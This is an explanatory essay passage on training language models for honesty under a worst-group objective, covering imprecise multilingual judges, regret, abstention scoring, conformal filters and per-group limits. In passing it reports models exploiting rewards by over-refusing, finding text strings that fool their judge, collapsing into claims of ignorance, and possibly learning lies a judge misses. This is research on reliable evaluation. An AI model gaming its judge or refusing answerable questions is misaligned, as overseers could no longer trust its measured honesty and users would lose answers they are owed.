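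When lies are rare among a model's outputs, the developer has to make them appear in training. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for mathematics that could be adapted to honesty. It counts how often a prompt's sampled answers are all correct, and encourages more exploration on prompts where this happens until wrong answers appear. With honesty, the extra exploration might produce lies that the model would never tell in ordinary use, so training against them could miss the lies it would tell.

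### A maximum over an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge flags a share c_g of the lies in group g, and wrongly flags a share f_g of the honest answers. The measured dishonesty rate M_g is then

M_g = c_g × D_g + f_g × (1 − D_g)

Three invented groups show how far this can differ from the true rate.

| Group | True rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
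| Bengali questions | 2% | 60% | 15% | 15.9% |
| Uncheckable questions | 40% | 10% | 0% | 4.0% |

The objective would put its weight on the Bengali questions, where the model lies least, and give the least weight to the group with the highest true rate of lying. The weight would stay on Bengali because the measured rate there would be 15% even if the model never lied. Concentrating on Bengali is also inefficient. The difference in mean reward between honest and dishonest answers, c_g − f_g, is 0.45 in Bengali and 0.89 in English, so at the same honesty rate an update on Bengali questions improves honesty about half as much as one on English questions.

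Those numbers are invented, but model judges are in fact less reliable in some languages than in others. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge answers in 25 languages. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and it was particularly poor in languages with little training text. Larger judges were not reliably more consistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which model judges agreed with people fairly well when comparing two answers but less when scoring a single answer, especially in Bengali and Odia. Another study in the review never checked its judge against people.

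Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, show how label errors concentrated in one group affect an objective that minimizes the highest group loss. They trained a linear classifier on three groups and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of them. That group always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained only on it. Group DRO had a worst-group test loss of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favors groups whose updates lower the loss across all groups. A deep network on handwritten digits showed the same trend.

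One remedy is to subtract the lowest loss achievable in each group from the model's loss in that group, as Oren and colleagues did for unpredictable text. The difference is the group's regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) minimize the highest regret in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In their example, values in one group are always 0.1, and values in the other are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both groups, and its predictions are scored by squared loss.

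| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because of the noise in the random group, although 0.3 is a much better compromise between the group means of 0.1 and 0.5. Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimizing the highest regret selects a bad model. Suppose model F has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two groups, model G has 0.51 and 0.4, and a third model has 0 and 1. Regret is the difference between a model's loss in a group and the lowest loss any model has there. The third model has the lowest loss in the first group, so F's highest regret is 0.5 and G's is 0.51. Minimizing the highest regret therefore selects F, despite its loss of 0.9 in the second group.

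Lying should be easier to handle, because the best achievable rate is plausibly the same everywhere. A model can always say what it believes, so the lowest true rate is zero and the lowest measured rate is f_g. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

D_g = (M_g − f_g) / (c_g − f_g)

which recovers 5% for English and 2% for Bengali. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into its estimates, and has a version in which they vary between parts of the data.

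The correction requires a lot of human labeling, because people have to measure the judge's errors in every group. With 200 honest Bengali answers, the estimate of f_g has a standard error of 2.5 points. The correction divides by 0.45, which raises the standard error to 5.6 points, far more than the 2% the developer is trying to measure. Reducing it to half a point takes about 25,000 labels. Correcting the training signal has limits too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that one common correction becomes noisy as c_g − f_g shrinks. Another correction failed when the wrong labels were correlated with the model's own errors, even when it was given the true error rates.

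A better judge is therefore the best remedy. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), replacing a weaker judge with Claude 4.5 largely overcame the weaker judge's persistent misjudgments on one reasoning task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if a judge is no better than chance at telling lies from honest answers (c_g no higher than f_g), more reinforcement learning either stagnates or makes the model worse. It also finds that accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting right ones. For honesty, accepting a wrong answer means missing a lie, and missed lies also hide a group from the maximum by making it look more honest than it is.

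Training also rewards the model for finding the judge's weaknesses. In one experiment, *Checking the Checkers* retrained a judge on strings of text that had fooled it. The mean number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, but newly discovered strings still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Honesty by abstaining

If the judge follows Ren and colleagues and doesn't count evasions as lies, a model that always says "I don't know" would score perfectly on the worst-group objective, just as one that always says "No comment" would on TruthfulQA. Safety training has had a similar problem. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on a learned safety reward and found that GRPO did poorly, which it attributes to models exploiting the reward by refusing too much. Adding preference data reduced the problem.

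Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mostly worry about the opposite incentive. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does better by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target t with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, an answer earns on average

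p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

This rule rewards useful answers as well as caution, but it can fail during training. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that abstaining scores better on average than answering once the penalty exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is now the model's average success rate. Their small model solved 70.1% of its school mathematics problems, which gives a threshold of 2.3. A penalty of 9 corresponds to a ratio of 0.78 on their scale, the level at which both of their runs collapsed into claims of ignorance. The scoring rule assumes that a model can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. A model that can't yet do this may learn from its average success rate instead, and stop answering problems it could solve.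 It would be safer to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model's estimates improve.

The objective also needs an explicit usefulness requirement, and an average one won't do. A model could refuse every question in a group with 0.1% of traffic and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of average usefulness. The requirement has to apply to each group:

min over θ of [ max over g of D_g(θ) ], subject to U_g(θ) ≥ u_g for every g

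U_g is better measured as the share of questions the model answers directly among those on which it has a stable belief. Ren and colleagues' neutral questions can identify those questions. If U_g covered all questions, a high minimum would force the model to guess in groups where it knows little. A developer who can't meet a minimum on U_g could openly restrict the model's scope. *Truthful AI* (2021) notes that worst-case truthfulness is easier for a system that answers questions on only a specific set of topics.

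### Memorizing a small group

Suppose 100 of 100,000 training questions belong to the rare group, and the objective gives that group half of the samples. After 100,000 draws, the model has seen each of those 100 questions about 500 times. It could memorize honest answers to them, as image networks memorized their rare pictures, and still lie when answering new questions from the group.

The best remedy is to collect more questions, which are cheaper to collect than photographs of waterbirds on land and which models can help write. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to paraphrase questions in ways that keep the meaning but make other models more likely to answer wrongly. Light fine-tuning on the paraphrases made answers more robust, although the experiment is preliminary and relies on a model judge. But a model that has memorized 100 facts can probably repeat them however the questions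 are worded. The held-out questions used to decide when to stop training should therefore cover different facts, and preferably come from different writers.

Whether anything can carry over depends on the kind of honesty. A model can learn a general habit of stating its beliefs, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from that habit. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship in simple word-pair models and found that the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%.

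Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Repetition makes the model favor statements it has learned well. Extra weight on a group of obscure facts can therefore teach the model to admit ignorance, but it can't teach the model facts it hasn't seen.

### Limits, searches and filters

A developer could set a limit for each group instead of minimizing the highest rate:

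min over θ of the average loss, subject to D_g(θ) ≤ ε_g for every g

Agarwal and Zhang discuss a similar formulation that caps each group's regret. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as also using a constraint, maximizing a helpfulness reward while limiting a learned harmfulness score. In training, a group's penalty rises while the group is over its limit and falls toward zero once it is under.

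Suppose the model lies in 0.4% of answers about medicine and 0.05% of answers about everything else, and each group's limit is 0.1%. Enforcing the limits and minimizing the highest rate would both reduce lies about medicine first. Once medicine is below 0.1%, the limits leave the model free to improve in other ways, while minimizing the highest rate continues to target whichever group is worst, however low its rate. A developer can also set stricter limits where lies do more harm. But a limit may be impossible to meet. If the judge wrongly flags 15% of honest answers in some group, even a fully honest model would have a measured rate of 15% there, and the penalty on that group would keep growing.

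Neither method finds groups that are missing from the list. Adversarial training can search for them, and *Truthful AI* suggests having other AI systems generate many test situations. Each cluster of failures could then become a new group, so adversarial search is more a complement to a worst-group objective than an alternative.

A filter removes doubtful claims from a model's answers without changing the model. It usually splits an answer into claims, scores the reliability of each, and deletes those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the developer takes a sample of labeled answers and finds, for each one, the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim. For a 90% guarantee, the developer uses roughly the 90th percentile of these values. A new filtered answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, provided it comes from the same distribution as the sample.

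Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, object that this guarantee holds only on average. They let the cutoff vary with features of the question so that the guarantee holds within each group. They tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims per biography. They grouped the people by how often their pages were viewed. The error rate varied with the subject's popularity under a single cutoff, but their method matched the target rate in every group, including the least-viewed pages, which made up 1.5% of the data. The filter deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

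Strict guarantees make answers much less useful. On medical questions, filtering answers to ensure a 90% probability of no unsupported claims kept only 24% of the claims when the filter used a standard score and 39% when it used an improved one. To keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, Cherian and colleagues had to lower the guaranteed probability to between 50% and 85%, depending on the question. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for each group, but warns that a valid filter may keep too few claims to be useful.

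Lower error rates require more labels too. With an allowed error rate of α, each group needs at least 1/α − 1 labeled answers before the method can set a cutoff that doesn't delete everything. That is nine answers for 10% and 999 for 0.1%. Filters avoid the memorization problem because the labeled sample is separate from the training data, but they still depend on a judge, and Cherian and colleagues used language models to label the claims. Their scores also estimate whether a claim is true, not whether the model that wrote it believes it, so a filter against lying would have to compare each claim with that model's answers to neutral questions.

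### The case for and against

The strongest argument for the objective is that a model can become more honest in one group without becoming less honest in another. Moving a linear classifier's boundary to help a minority group may cause more errors on the majority, but a language model doesn't have to lie about history to be honest about medicine. If an honest answer is available in every group, concentrating on the worst group should do little harm elsewhere, whereas training for average performance may leave a rare group's failures in place almost indefinitely. The objective looks most promising when the developer already knows of a group in which the model often lies, has a judge that works there, and can produce plenty of new questions.

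A developer who has all of those things may still not need a maximum. Sampling the groups equally did about as well as group DRO on the image benchmarks, and setting a limit for each group removes the pressure once that group is good enough. The maximum pushes training strongly toward whichever group looks worst, and that group may look worst more because of the judge's mistakes than the model's lies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the worst case is not always the right benchmark, even for robust training. It also describes how the score from a learned reward can keep rising during training while a more reliable measure improves and then gets worse. Similarly, a model under heavy pressure to lower its measured lying rate could learn to tell lies that the judge doesn't catch.
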